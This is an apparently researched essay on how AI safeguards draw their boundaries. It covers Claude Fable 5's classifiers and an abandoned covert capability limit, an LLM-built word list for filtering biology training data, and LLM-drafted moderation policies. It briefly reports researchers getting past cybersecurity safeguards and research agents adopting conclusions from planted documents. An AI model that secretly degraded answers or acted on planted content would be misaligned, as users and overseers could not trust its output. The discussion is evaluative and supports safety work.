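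Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". This argument supports enforcing the ban whether or not the safeguard is hidden, and Anthropic repeats it almost word for word in the revised system card, where the safeguard is visible. The reason for hiding it was presumably that a rival who sees a block knows to rephrase the request, but can't tell from a mediocre answer that a safeguard was triggered.

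Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. This did not reassure critics such as Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models and called the policy "anti-science", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, who called it "secret sabotage". A low rate doesn't help much when the effect is hidden, because everyone who does this kind of work has reason to doubt every disappointing answer.

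Anthropic backed down within about two days. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. In its apology, Anthropic did not explain what it had traded off. Secrecy may have made the ban harder to evade, but only by leaving users unable to trust the product or report mistakes. Anthropic now openly routes flagged requests to an Opus model, as it does for biology.

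The episode is mixed evidence on whether outsiders can audit such safeguards. Outsiders learned of the hidden safeguard only because Anthropic disclosed it in a 319-page document, and Anthropic quickly changed it in response to public criticism. But outsiders could judge the plan only from the company's description. The current system card notes the change in its changelog but no longer contains the original passage, which survives in quotations like Willison's.

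Even a disclosed switch can be easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains how independent evaluators could miss one when they ran Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The tool recorded each switch in a log separate from the answer, so evaluators who didn't search the logs could easily credit Fable 5 with answers that Opus 4.8 had written.

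### How a government order moved the cybersecurity boundary

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both new models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

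Anthropic did not think this was dangerous. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and competitors' models, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution. In other words, the Amazon researchers had reached the safety margin, which exists to absorb this kind of failure.

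Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a stricter classifier and restored access on 1 July. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't publish a figure for the increase.

So the boundary moved even though Anthropic's view of the risk had not changed. The government may have had good reasons for wanting more caution, and a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own safeguards. But the programmers who had more of their work blocked in July had no say in the decision. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's first prototype was also hard to get past, but it blocked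 far too much.

In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, the security firm Luta Security welcomed the model's return but objected that its filters still flagged defensive work and sent defenders to weaker models. The firm worries that attackers don't have to accept the same delay. A wide margin in cybersecurity can therefore reduce security as well as convenience, because the people it turns away include those who repair vulnerabilities.

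### What changed in August

Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in early August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several weeks of work on the classifier's constitution. The company rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, used it to develop new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to a weaker model.

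Anthropic says that "we" rewrote the constitution and "we" developed the data, but it doesn't say whether a language model drafted any of the rules or wrote any of the examples. It doesn't say so in its account of the July cybersecurity classifier either. A model wrote the training examples for the earlier chemical-weapons filter, and Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its previous work, but that doesn't establish who wrote the rules or examples this time. Anthropic does say that the classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, apply the boundary to each request.

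The expert comments go beyond the testing of the earlier filter, which focused on attacks. But Anthropic doesn't name the experts or say what they disagreed about or which suggestions it rejected. The post doesn't include the constitution, so outsiders can't compare the old rules with the new ones.

The 85 per cent figure means that if the old filter diverted 1,000 biology requests, the new one would divert about 150. It doesn't measure how many of those 150 are harmless or how many risky requests now get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no rate.

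After the change, Fable 5 could help more with laboratory results, symptoms, school biology and clinical work. The filters still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic's help page also lists drug design. The company accepted that this left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic defended these remaining blocks by pointing out that good and bad research often involve the same steps. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A skilled attacker can use this overlap to present a weapons project as ordinary research. Anthropic also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes.

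This argument is stronger than the one for the June filter. The school questions were easy to tell from weapons work, and Anthropic lacked only the time to teach a classifier the difference. In virology, the text of a request may not show the difference. If it doesn't, better wording and more examples won't help much, and someone has to find out who is asking.

The new rules still leave hard cases. A nurse's question about how to clean mustard gas off a patient's skin is clinical, which the August changes favour, but it also concerns toxicology. It is unclear from Anthropic's public descriptions which takes precedence.

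The boundary also depends on which model answers. Blocked biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another DeepLearning.AI article, explains that Opus 5 doesn't pass such questions to a weaker model, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in biology. The same toxicology question can therefore be off limits for Fable 5 and acceptable for Opus 5. This is consistent if the policy is to limit how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, but it means nobody can work out the boundary from the question alone.

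### Contesting a block

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a user who thinks a block is wrong can edit the message and try again, accept the weaker model's answer, or report the mistake through a "Send feedback" button. Anthropic uses the reports to improve the filters, but its help page includes no promise to reply or to rule on the individual case.

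Security specialists with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply for different treatment through the Cyber Verification Program, although the help page offers this for Opus models rather than Fable 5. Anthropic also has a verification programme that gives life-science professionals more permissive safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later version, many biology and cybersecurity requests still go to weaker models, and affected teams can apply to verification programmes in both fields. These programmes address the problem that the August revision could not, because they check the person instead of the wording. Like the exemptions from Anthropic's earlier filters, they suit organisations better than individuals.

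Anthropic gives more attention to reports that the filter lets too much through than to reports of wrongful blocks. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun to draft a scale for the severity of a jailbreak, based on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily it leads to an attack and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has announced no similar scale for wrongful blocks, on which blocking a vaccine researcher's project would presumably count as more severe than blocking help with homework.

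Probing the boundary can also cost money. Anthropic charges developers for some requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development filters block before any answer appears. It introduced the charge to disrupt coordinated attacks, but honest testers pay it too. Anthropic said it chose these filters because they had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, which implies that the cybersecurity filter still blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, so it can measure mistakes on real requests in a way that no outsider can.

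### The November hold on new releases

In June, Anthropic accepted a crude filter so that it could release a powerful model early. By the end of November, it had chosen to delay its next models instead. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

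The decision is consistent with how a safety margin works. As a model becomes more capable, each harmful request that gets through can do more harm, so a filter of the same quality needs a wider margin. In June, the margin Anthropic was comfortable with already covered nearly all of biology. Widening it for a stronger model would divert more of the work that people want the model for, and at some point it makes more sense to wait for a better classifier.

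In this passage, Amodei doesn't say which classifiers fell short, or whether they missed too many attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. His reference to what more capable models require suggests that the problem was missed attacks. He also gives no threshold for ending the hold, which leaves Anthropic to decide when its filters are good enough.

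## A model-written word list for filtering training data

Claude Fable 5's filters work only because Anthropic runs the model on its own computers. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its numerical settings, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters or retrain it. One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training text so that the model doesn't learn it. This requires an automated way to sort hundreds of millions of documents, far more than people could read.

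For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a language model compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from biology related to biological weapons, then searched the training data for them. The team came from the research organisation EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

The team took its target from WMDP-Bio instead of writing its own policy. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test, written by subject experts, of knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what someone making a weapon would need. The test's makers also supplied 24,453 scientific papers containing such knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues openly set aside the question of where the boundary should lie, so their filter can be no more valid than the test and the papers.

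### Building the list

The list took three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, read 15,231 of the risky papers and extracted specialised terms from each. Its instructions told it to skip everyday words and those that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus".
2. The same model looked at each term on its own and marked it 1 if it was relevant to biological risk and 0 if it wasn't. Matching any one criterion was enough for a 1.
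3. The team kept a term only if risky papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in the labelled papers. It chose this cut-off by trying several on a separate set of documents.

The second and third steps could only delete terms, so any term that Llama missed in all 15,231 papers would stay off the list.

A program then searched every training document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two terms stayed in the training data. The team's "strong" filter removed all the others. Its "weak" filter sent some of them to a second check by ModernBERT-Large, a small language model trained as a classifier. Because searching for words takes little computation, even the most thorough version of the filter added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

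The classifier was trained on 198,184 documents, of which 67,517 were examples of forbidden material. Of these examples, 15,231 were the original papers and 6,485 were web documents that Llama 3.3 had labelled. The other 45,801 were versions that a Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge outside a journal. Models wrote or labelled 77 per cent of the forbidden examples. Llama's instructions for labelling were to count borderline text as forbidden and to favour that label for technical text about COVID.

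The classifier gives each passage a score from 0 to 1. The team removed a document if any passage scored above 0.0105, which cut about 5 per cent of the data for the final phase of training.

| | Main training data | Final training phase |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 409.9 million | 89.1 million |
| Contained two or more listed terms | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Removed after the second check, cut-off 0.0105 | – | 4.96% |
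| Removed after the second check, cut-off 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The weak filter used the list alone on the main data and added the second check in the final phase. As the last two rows show, raising the cut-off to 0.5 would have more than halved the removals in that phase without changing any terms or labels.

### How often the list was wrong

On test documents from the WMDP collection, the list had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 58 per cent. When the team added web documents labelled by Llama, recall stayed at 98 per cent and precision fell to 44 per cent.

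The 98 per cent recall figure in effect covers only scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, from the same collection that supplied the terms. The test could not find forbidden web pages that the list had missed, because Llama had labelled only web documents that the list had already flagged. The list is much more likely to miss a forum post that explains a method in plain words, and nobody measured how often that happens.

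Llama's labels also roughly indicate how much harmless web text the list flagged. Llama classed only 11 per cent of about 75,000 flagged documents as forbidden, even though it was told to include borderline cases. If that sample is typical, about 30 million of the 34.5 million documents the list removed from the main training data were harmless by Llama's standard. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their false-positive rates are probably high. They did not measure errors on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They also give no error rate for the second classifier.

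Some harmless documents failed even the second check. The paper's random examples include a news report on oil prices that mentions a COVID variant, an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

Ordinary laboratory vocabulary causes similar trouble. The list includes "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that copies DNA. Laboratories use it in many routine genetic tests, but researchers who study dangerous viruses use it too, which is presumably why it is on the list. The list also includes "bioinformatics", the use of computing to analyse biological data. A student's guide to identifying fish from their DNA could easily contain both terms, which is enough to flag it. Requiring two terms keeps a single coincidental match from flagging a document, but laboratory terms tend to appear together.

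Lists written by people can be just as broad. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a list that researchers compiled by hand to remove text about AI turning against humans, with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". They aimed to catch all 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10 per cent of the training data. The list also flagged documents about ecology and the military. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the blocked-word list for C4, a large collection of web text, rejects about half the pages in one test collection because they discuss sexual selection, the evolutionary process behind the peacock's tail.

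### What the filtered models knew

The team trained models with 6.9 billion *parameters*, or numerical settings, on filtered and unfiltered data, then tested them on WMDP-Bio in two formats. In the first, the prompt listed all four answers and the model picked one. In the second, the prompt never showed the answers together, and the team counted the answer the model rated most probable as its choice. Guessing would score 25 per cent in either format.

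| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area, answers shown together | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Forbidden area, answers rated separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

When the answers were rated separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their higher scores in the other format may come partly from clues in the wording. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The team had removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues probably remained.

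General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's apparent gain came almost entirely from one test, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. These averages don't measure whether a virologist would find the model less useful.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, concludes that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. That is reasonable for training data, where a model that misses one harmless article can learn the same facts from another. False positives matter more in a filter that runs while people use a model, because each one affects somebody who wanted an answer.

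The team also tried to undo the filtering by *fine-tuning* the models (training them further) on the risky papers. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words), the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. But they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed facts from the models but not the ability to use them.

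### Later findings

Deleting a whole document because of a few terms is wasteful. Removing individual tokens instead might take only a sentence or two out of the guide to identifying fish. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, ended up no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as models grew.

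Other results suggest that the ignorance can be easier to undo. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also tested medical knowledge and found that about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning brought a filtered model with a billion parameters back to the unfiltered model's level. Regularly training the model to get medical text wrong, alongside its normal training, raised the figure to about 2.1 million. Both numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in the earlier experiment. The studies aren't directly comparable, because *DETER* used smaller models and measured how well they predicted medical text instead of how well they answered exam questions, but the 300 million figure clearly can't be relied on in general.

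The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Word lists suit such fields because a subject like virology has its own vocabulary, unlike a behaviour such as dishonesty. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the harder problem of whether a model could develop dangerous abilities from harmless documents that a filter had correctly approved. If so, even classifying every document correctly would not be enough to limit what the model can do.

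Companies have begun to use the method on much larger models. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cybersecurity data from the training material (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the model scored 81 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent without these measures.

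Kyle O'Brien, the 2025 study's lead author, called that result "pretty weak". In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) argued that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune them or put the missing knowledge in the prompt. He worried that his own paper had been too optimistic. In 2025, he had played down the danger of giving a model search tools because an attacker could do the searching without it. By late 2026, he no longer found this convincing, because models could do so much of the work that came after the search.

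### A list compared with a rule

Applying a word list takes no judgement, so two people who run the same list on the same document get the same result. A critic can also point to the exact terms that caused a removal. Anthropic's published chemical-weapons constitution is easier to understand than a list of 6,178 technical terms, but it doesn't allow this kind of check.

A word list doesn't include the reasons for its entries. A reader can argue that a guide to identifying fish falls outside a rule against instructions for making viruses more dangerous, but the entry "Taq DNA polymerase" comes with no stated reason to dispute. In this case, nobody recorded the reasons, because the instructions for the second step told Llama to answer "with no explanation or reasoning". The printed sample of the list includes "coronaviruses", although Llama's instructions had told it to skip "coronavirus".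 That may be a mistake, or Llama may have treated the plural as a technical term for a family of viruses, and there is no way to tell which from the list.

Lists also go out of date. If scientists discover a new strain or rename an old technique, the new name stays off the list until somebody adds it. A written rule covers the new case immediately, as long as whoever applies the rule recognises the case.

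Combining a list with a classifier solves only part of this. The classifier checks only the documents that the list flags, so it can clear a harmless one but can't catch a dangerous one that the list missed. More than 90 per cent of the documents went into training without a second check. This is a good reason to make the list too broad, and O'Brien and colleagues did so deliberately.

### Who could check it

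The paper describes no human review of the terms. Experts chose the source papers, and the team wrote the prompts and set the cut-offs, but Llama proposed the terms and judged their relevance. It then labelled web documents for the classifier meant to correct the list's mistakes. A misunderstanding by Llama could therefore affect every stage.

The paper prints 100 randomly chosen terms, or 1.6 per cent of the list. The team also released its models and filtering code, but it blacked out the criteria in its prompts and withheld its dataset of filtered documents. EleutherAI explains that it could be fairly open because the knowledge was a stand-in for something dangerous. A list drawn from real weapons research would be riskier to publish, because terms taken from the most dangerous papers and pruned for relevance would make excellent search terms for a beginner. Filters are often kept secret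 to stop people from evading them, but evasion matters less here because few people who write web pages are trying to get them into a model's training data.

A random sample allows a partial audit. If a biologist judged 20 of the 100 printed terms too general, the share for the whole list would probably be between 13 and 29 per cent. But an auditor can't find missing terms from a sample. They have to look up terms of their own choosing, either in the full list or through an operator willing to answer queries about it. Without the criteria, the auditor also can't tell whether a bad entry came from bad instructions or from Llama's failure to follow good ones.

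O'Brien and colleagues faced the same difficulty. The WMDP team had used its own keyword list to keep risky papers out of the general-biology collection and did not share it. Part of the boundary that Llama's list reproduces therefore came from an older list that O'Brien and colleagues could not inspect.

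## Moderation policies drafted from a one-sentence definition

O'Brien and colleagues could borrow their boundary from a test that subject experts had written. A company that needs rules for a new kind of content may start with only a sentence, such as a ban on advertisements that mislead people about money. Experts normally expand that sentence into a policy, sometimes using a model to spot ambiguities. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues had a model write the whole policy from what it found on the web. The team came from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Taboola, a company that places advertisements on other companies' websites.

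### From a sentence to a rulebook

Their system, Deep Policy Research, takes a short definition of one forbidden category. The definition of harassment, for example, covers content that "may be used to torment or annoy individuals in real life" or that makes harassment more likely. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that compiled the word list for O'Brien and colleagues, then goes through the same steps three times:

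1. It reads a summary of the rules so far and writes Google searches aimed at gaps, unclear definitions and edge cases.
2. It extracts rules from the search results and copies out the exact passage that supports each one.
3. It criticises its own rules, scoring each from 0 to 10 for relevance, dropping vague ones and merging those that overlap. If two rules conflict, it is supposed to prefer the one with more sources or better ones.
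4. It picks a key phrase for each rule, and a standard program sorts the phrases into 20 clusters. The model names the clusters, writes a short introduction to each and combines any that cover the same ground.

The result is an indexed document that serves as both the policy and the starting point for the next round of searches. No person edits it during this process. The finished policies ranged from about 25 rules on sexual content to 163 on financial claims, judging by the number of ratings reviewers later gave.

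### Results on text

Wu and colleagues first used labelled texts that OpenAI had published, covering sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm. Two small reader models were given a policy in their prompt and judged each text as safe or unsafe. Only the policy changed between runs, so any difference in average F1 score came from the policy.

| What the reader model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
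|---|---|---|
| Six labelled examples | 0.707 | 0.741 |
| The one-sentence definition | 0.752 | 0.810 |
| A policy from OpenAI's general research agent | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| A policy from Deep Policy Research | 0.792 | 0.831 |

The drafted policies helped, but the reader models achieved most of their performance with the one-sentence definition alone, using what they already knew about hate or violence. The gains were also uneven. The system scored slightly below the bare definition on sexual content with Llama (0.910 against 0.916) and on hate with Qwen (0.811 against 0.817), although Wu and colleagues write that it beat the definition in every category. More than three-quarters of Qwen's total gain came from harassment, where F1 rose from 0.670 to 0.752. This makes sense because the harassment definition gives a reader little to apply beyond whether something annoys somebody, and almost anything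 can.

### Results on advertisements

The second experiment compared machine-drafted policy sections with sections written by experts. Taboola's reviewers check an advertisement's text and small image against a long policy that has a section for each kind of problem. The team replaced one section at a time with a machine-drafted version and left the rest unchanged. GPT-4o then judged the advertisements.

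| Section in use | Misrepresentation | Finance claims | Exploitative | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.793 | 0.714 |
| One-sentence definition | 0.701 | 0.553 | 0.839 | 0.679 |
| Machine-drafted | 0.727 | 0.597 | 0.908 | 0.786 |
| Expert-written | 0.740 | 0.833 | 0.920 | 0.893 |

On average, the machine-drafted sections provided about 45 per cent of the improvement that the experts' sections did. The figure was 90 per cent for exploitative images and 29 per cent for finance claims.

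On exploitative images, the results with the experts' section and the machine's probably differ by only one advertisement. Every score in that column is a multiple of 1/87, which suggests that the test had 87 advertisements and that the scores are the share judged correctly, although the paper calls them F1. If so, GPT-4o got 80 right with the experts' section and 79 with the machine's. When the team took a majority vote over ten answers, the machine's section was ahead by one. The same arithmetic gives only 28 advertisements for the offensive category. For finance claims, it gives 95 correct out of 114 with the experts' section and 68 with the machine's, a gap far too large to be chance.

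According to Wu and colleagues, the finance result arose because Taboola's finance section depends on the company's own compliance language and on fine distinctions between disclaimers, and the open web has little information about either. This is surely part of the answer, since a search can't find a standard that a company hasn't published.

The one finance rule that the paper prints forbids words such as "secured" and "guaranteed" if the investment is not low risk. It comes from a financial regulator's page about misleading advertising. A regulator can investigate the investment, but GPT-4o saw only a line of text and a thumbnail, so it often could not know whether the condition applied.

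Three of Taboola's senior content reviewers also rated each of the model's rules. They gave the finance rules the top mark for internal usefulness 74 per cent of the time, more than for any other kind of advertisement, yet the finance section fell furthest short of the experts' version. The ratings are weak evidence, because the reviewers agreed with one another about finance slightly less than chance would predict. Even perfectly reliable ratings of individual rules would not show whether important rules were missing.

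### What the experts permit

The paper prints the experts' sections on exploitative and offensive advertisements, noting that the text is illustrative and does not represent official Taboola policy. The rules ban scenes of violence or disaster but allow coffins, urns, tombstones, funerals and mourners. They ban open wounds but allow bandages. They also ban car crashes that look likely to have killed someone, but allow cartoon crashes, as well as badly damaged cars if the people nearby have only minor injuries.

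Of the roughly 600 rules the model drafted in the two experiments, the paper prints 13, and none of them permits anything. The finance rule comes closest because it has a condition. The unprinted rules may include some exceptions, but the model's instructions for extracting rules mention only "nuances or edge cases", not what should be allowed.

Web pages are also a poor place to look for exceptions, because journalists write about advertisements that caused an outcry and ignore those that upset no one, such as a funeral director's picture of a coffin. Coffins are permitted because funeral directors need to advertise. That reason comes from outside the rule, as Holton's account of exceptions would predict.

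A model that applied the one-sentence definition literally might well block the coffin, since the definition singles out imagery "especially involving death". *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with more and less detailed versions of the policy of the social network Bluesky. Adding rules about each label's scope and exceptions roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. The experiment does not separate the effect of the exceptions from that of the other details. GPT-4o evidently handled most exploitative images without written exceptions, either because it allowed coffins without being told to or because few of the 87 advertisements called for an exception.

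Taking rules from official documents does not automatically solve this. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, has a model extract rules from official safety policies, which are more authoritative than a marketing blog. But its instructions cover only prohibited actions, so the model could leave out any permissions in the original policies.

The two sets of rules also differ in form. The experts write commands, while most of the machine's printed rules are descriptions, such as that exploitative advertisements "may use images of fatal car crashes to promote their message". A road-safety charity's advertisement may use such images too, and the description does not settle whether to block it. Wu and colleagues wanted each rule to state a condition and a decision, but most of the printed ones leave out the decision.

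The experts' rule on dead celebrities bans pictures of well-known people who died in the past six months. The model's rule covers exploiting a dead celebrity's image for financial gain. The experts' rule clearly allows an advertisement for a new Elvis Presley biography, but the model's rule requires someone to decide whether selling a biography is exploitation. The six-month limit is arbitrary, but anyone can check a date of death, and an advertiser who dislikes the limit knows exactly what to dispute.

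Some of the experts' rules, such as bans on marijuana leaves and sensational stories about the Amish, would be almost impossible to guess from the definitions. They presumably came from earlier complaints or business decisions, which a search engine cannot find.

### Quotations as an audit trail

Each machine-drafted rule comes with a quotation and a source. This is an advantage over the word list for filtering training data, which recorded no reasons. An outsider can check each rule against its source, and in several of the printed cases the source does not support the rule.

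The weakest example is a rule that messages related to sexual content often use fewer first-person pronouns, such as "I", and more second-person ones, such as "you". Harmless messages such as "Did you get your test results?" also fit this rule. It comes from a 2018 article in a student newspaper, The Daily Texan, about a study of 561 online chats. The researchers compared convicted sex offenders with *decoys*, undercover agents who posed as children, but did not compare sexual messages with other messages. One of them also explained in the article that pronouns are "not tied to content".

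The drafted policy on violence has a similar problem. The source contains a warning that idioms such as "bite the bullet" may seem harmless, and the model turned this into a rule that violent messages may contain innocent-looking idioms that desensitize people to violence. A reader model that followed this rule would treat ordinary office emails as suspect.

In other cases the rule is reasonable but the source is about something else. One self-harm rule covers instructions for hiding injuries. It comes from a press release by US Senator Michael Bennet about a chatbot that told a child how to cover a bruise before a visit from Child Protective Services. Colorado Public Radio's *Sen. Michael Bennet raises concerns about what chatbots may be saying* (2023) shows that he was worried about child protection, and a bruise in that setting suggests abuse by someone else.

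Another rule treats mocking religious references as offensive, and cites the dating app Bumble's billboards about vows of celibacy. According to Fortune (2024), the billboards caused outrage because some people thought the ads rejected women's autonomy. The experts' policy also forbids religious insensitivity, so the rule probably belongs, but the public reaction to Bumble is not evidence for it.

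A quotation therefore shows where a rule came from, but not that the rule follows from the passage or belongs in the policy. The system's own review is poorly equipped to catch either mistake, because the published instructions for scoring a rule's relevance supply only the definition and the rule, without the quotation. The method also depends on preferring better sources, but none of the published instructions explain how to judge a source's quality.

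General research agents have the same weakness. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes nonexistent sources from real ones that do not support the claim. In one evaluation it reports, the cited page supported the claim between 78 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the agent. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the passage cited and the reliability of the source. A policy needs one more check, because a true and well-sourced statement about harassment may still make a bad rule.

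### Coverage or early closure

Wu and colleagues also ran the harassment search for five rounds. More than 74 per cent of the final rules appeared in the first round, and after the second round the number of clusters grew by only 8 per cent. They took this as a sign of diminishing returns and settled on three rounds.

The search may have slowed because it had covered the subject, or because the model had run out of questions. Each new search starts from a summary of the existing rules, so the model looks for gaps it can recognise from that summary. If it never thinks of permitted uses, it never searches for them, and the count still levels off. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a test in which research agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly, which would have a similar effect.

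The finance policy suggests early closure. It had 163 rules, more than any other policy, but still lacked most of what made the experts' section useful. More rounds of the same search would probably not have helped, because the missing material was not on the web.

One way to estimate the total number of rules is to run the search twice from different starting questions and count the overlap. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the runs find *a* and *b* rules and share *c* of them, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *c*. For example, if two hypothetical runs find 50 rules each and share 40, the estimated total is about 63, so each run found most of them. If they share only 10, the estimate is 250. The estimate is too low if both runs tend to miss the same rules, which is likely when the same model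 writes both sets of questions.

### Influence through the pages a search returns

Whoever writes the pages that the search returns can probably influence the policy. Wu and colleagues did not test this, but an experiment with other research agents supports it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted false but credible-looking documents among the search results for 100 research tasks. An average of 54.7 per cent of reports endorsed the false conclusion when a document was planted, compared with none when it was not.

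The document's place in the search results hardly mattered. Agents adopted its conclusion 66.2 per cent of the time when it was near the top and 64.5 per cent when it was near the bottom. Five models had already identified every one of these documents as misleading when their only task was to check it. The agents adopted the conclusions anyway, perhaps because their task was to write a report. Telling agents to verify evidence and separately checking the finished report both helped, but neither solved the problem.

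Zhu and colleagues put the documents directly into the search results, so their figures don't account for the difficulty of getting a search engine to return a page. Once a page is returned, Deep Policy Research may be easier to influence than the agents they tested, because it extracts rules from one page at a time and a rule needs only one supporting passage. For example, a seller of risky investments could publish a "guide to compliant advertising" that says promises of high returns are acceptable with a disclaimer in small print. The model could turn that into a rule and attach an accurate quotation. If another rule contradicted it, the seller would benefit from publishing the same guide on several sites, because the system favors rules with more sources.

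Sources can bias a policy without anyone intending it. For advertisements, the system relied heavily on marketing websites, whose owners have an interest in what platforms allow. These sites also often write about notorious campaigns. The sources for the printed rules include articles about Bumble's billboards, an advertisement in which gerbils were fired from cannons, and another that used Princess Diana's death. A policy built from such articles will tend to describe famous scandals rather than the advertisements reviewers usually see, such as those for moisturiser and dental implants.

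A company could limit the search to sources it has approved, or have somebody read the source of every rule. Reading the sources for 163 finance rules would take a specialist a few days, which is still much less work than writing the policy from scratch.

### Accuracy as a test of a policy

Wu and colleagues judge a policy by *downstream accuracy*, which is how well a reader model classifies content with the policy in its prompt. The test is easy to run and repeat, and it revealed the failure on finance claims that the reviewers' ratings had not shown. But it measures the policy and the reader model together, and the model can classify content correctly without using the policy's rules.

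Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested directly whether models follow the policy they are given. They took content that broke a rule, then deleted that rule and kept the others, so that the content was now allowed. The small model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in only 64 per cent of cases, or 82 per cent if it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built specifically to apply supplied policies, changed its verdict in 36 per cent. Reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, although the policy's meaning stayed the same. The drafted policies in the text experiment raised average F1 by at most 4 points, so some of that gain could come from their layout as well as their content.

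A policy can also contain bad rules that don't lower its score. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy behind their decisions on 1,000 posts, each model cited only about half of the 177 rules. Some of the uncited rules may not have applied to those posts, and a model's explanation is an imperfect guide to what influenced it. But the rule about pronouns could easily go unused in a policy that scores well, until a different model applies the policy and follows that rule.

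The labels in the advertising experiment reflected Taboola's own standards. The low finance score shows that the model's rules differ from Taboola's, which is what Taboola wants to know, but not which rules protect investors better. In a new field with no labels yet, a company could draft a policy in an afternoon but would have no score to judge it by. By the time experts had labelled enough cases to produce a score, they would have drawn much of the boundary themselves.

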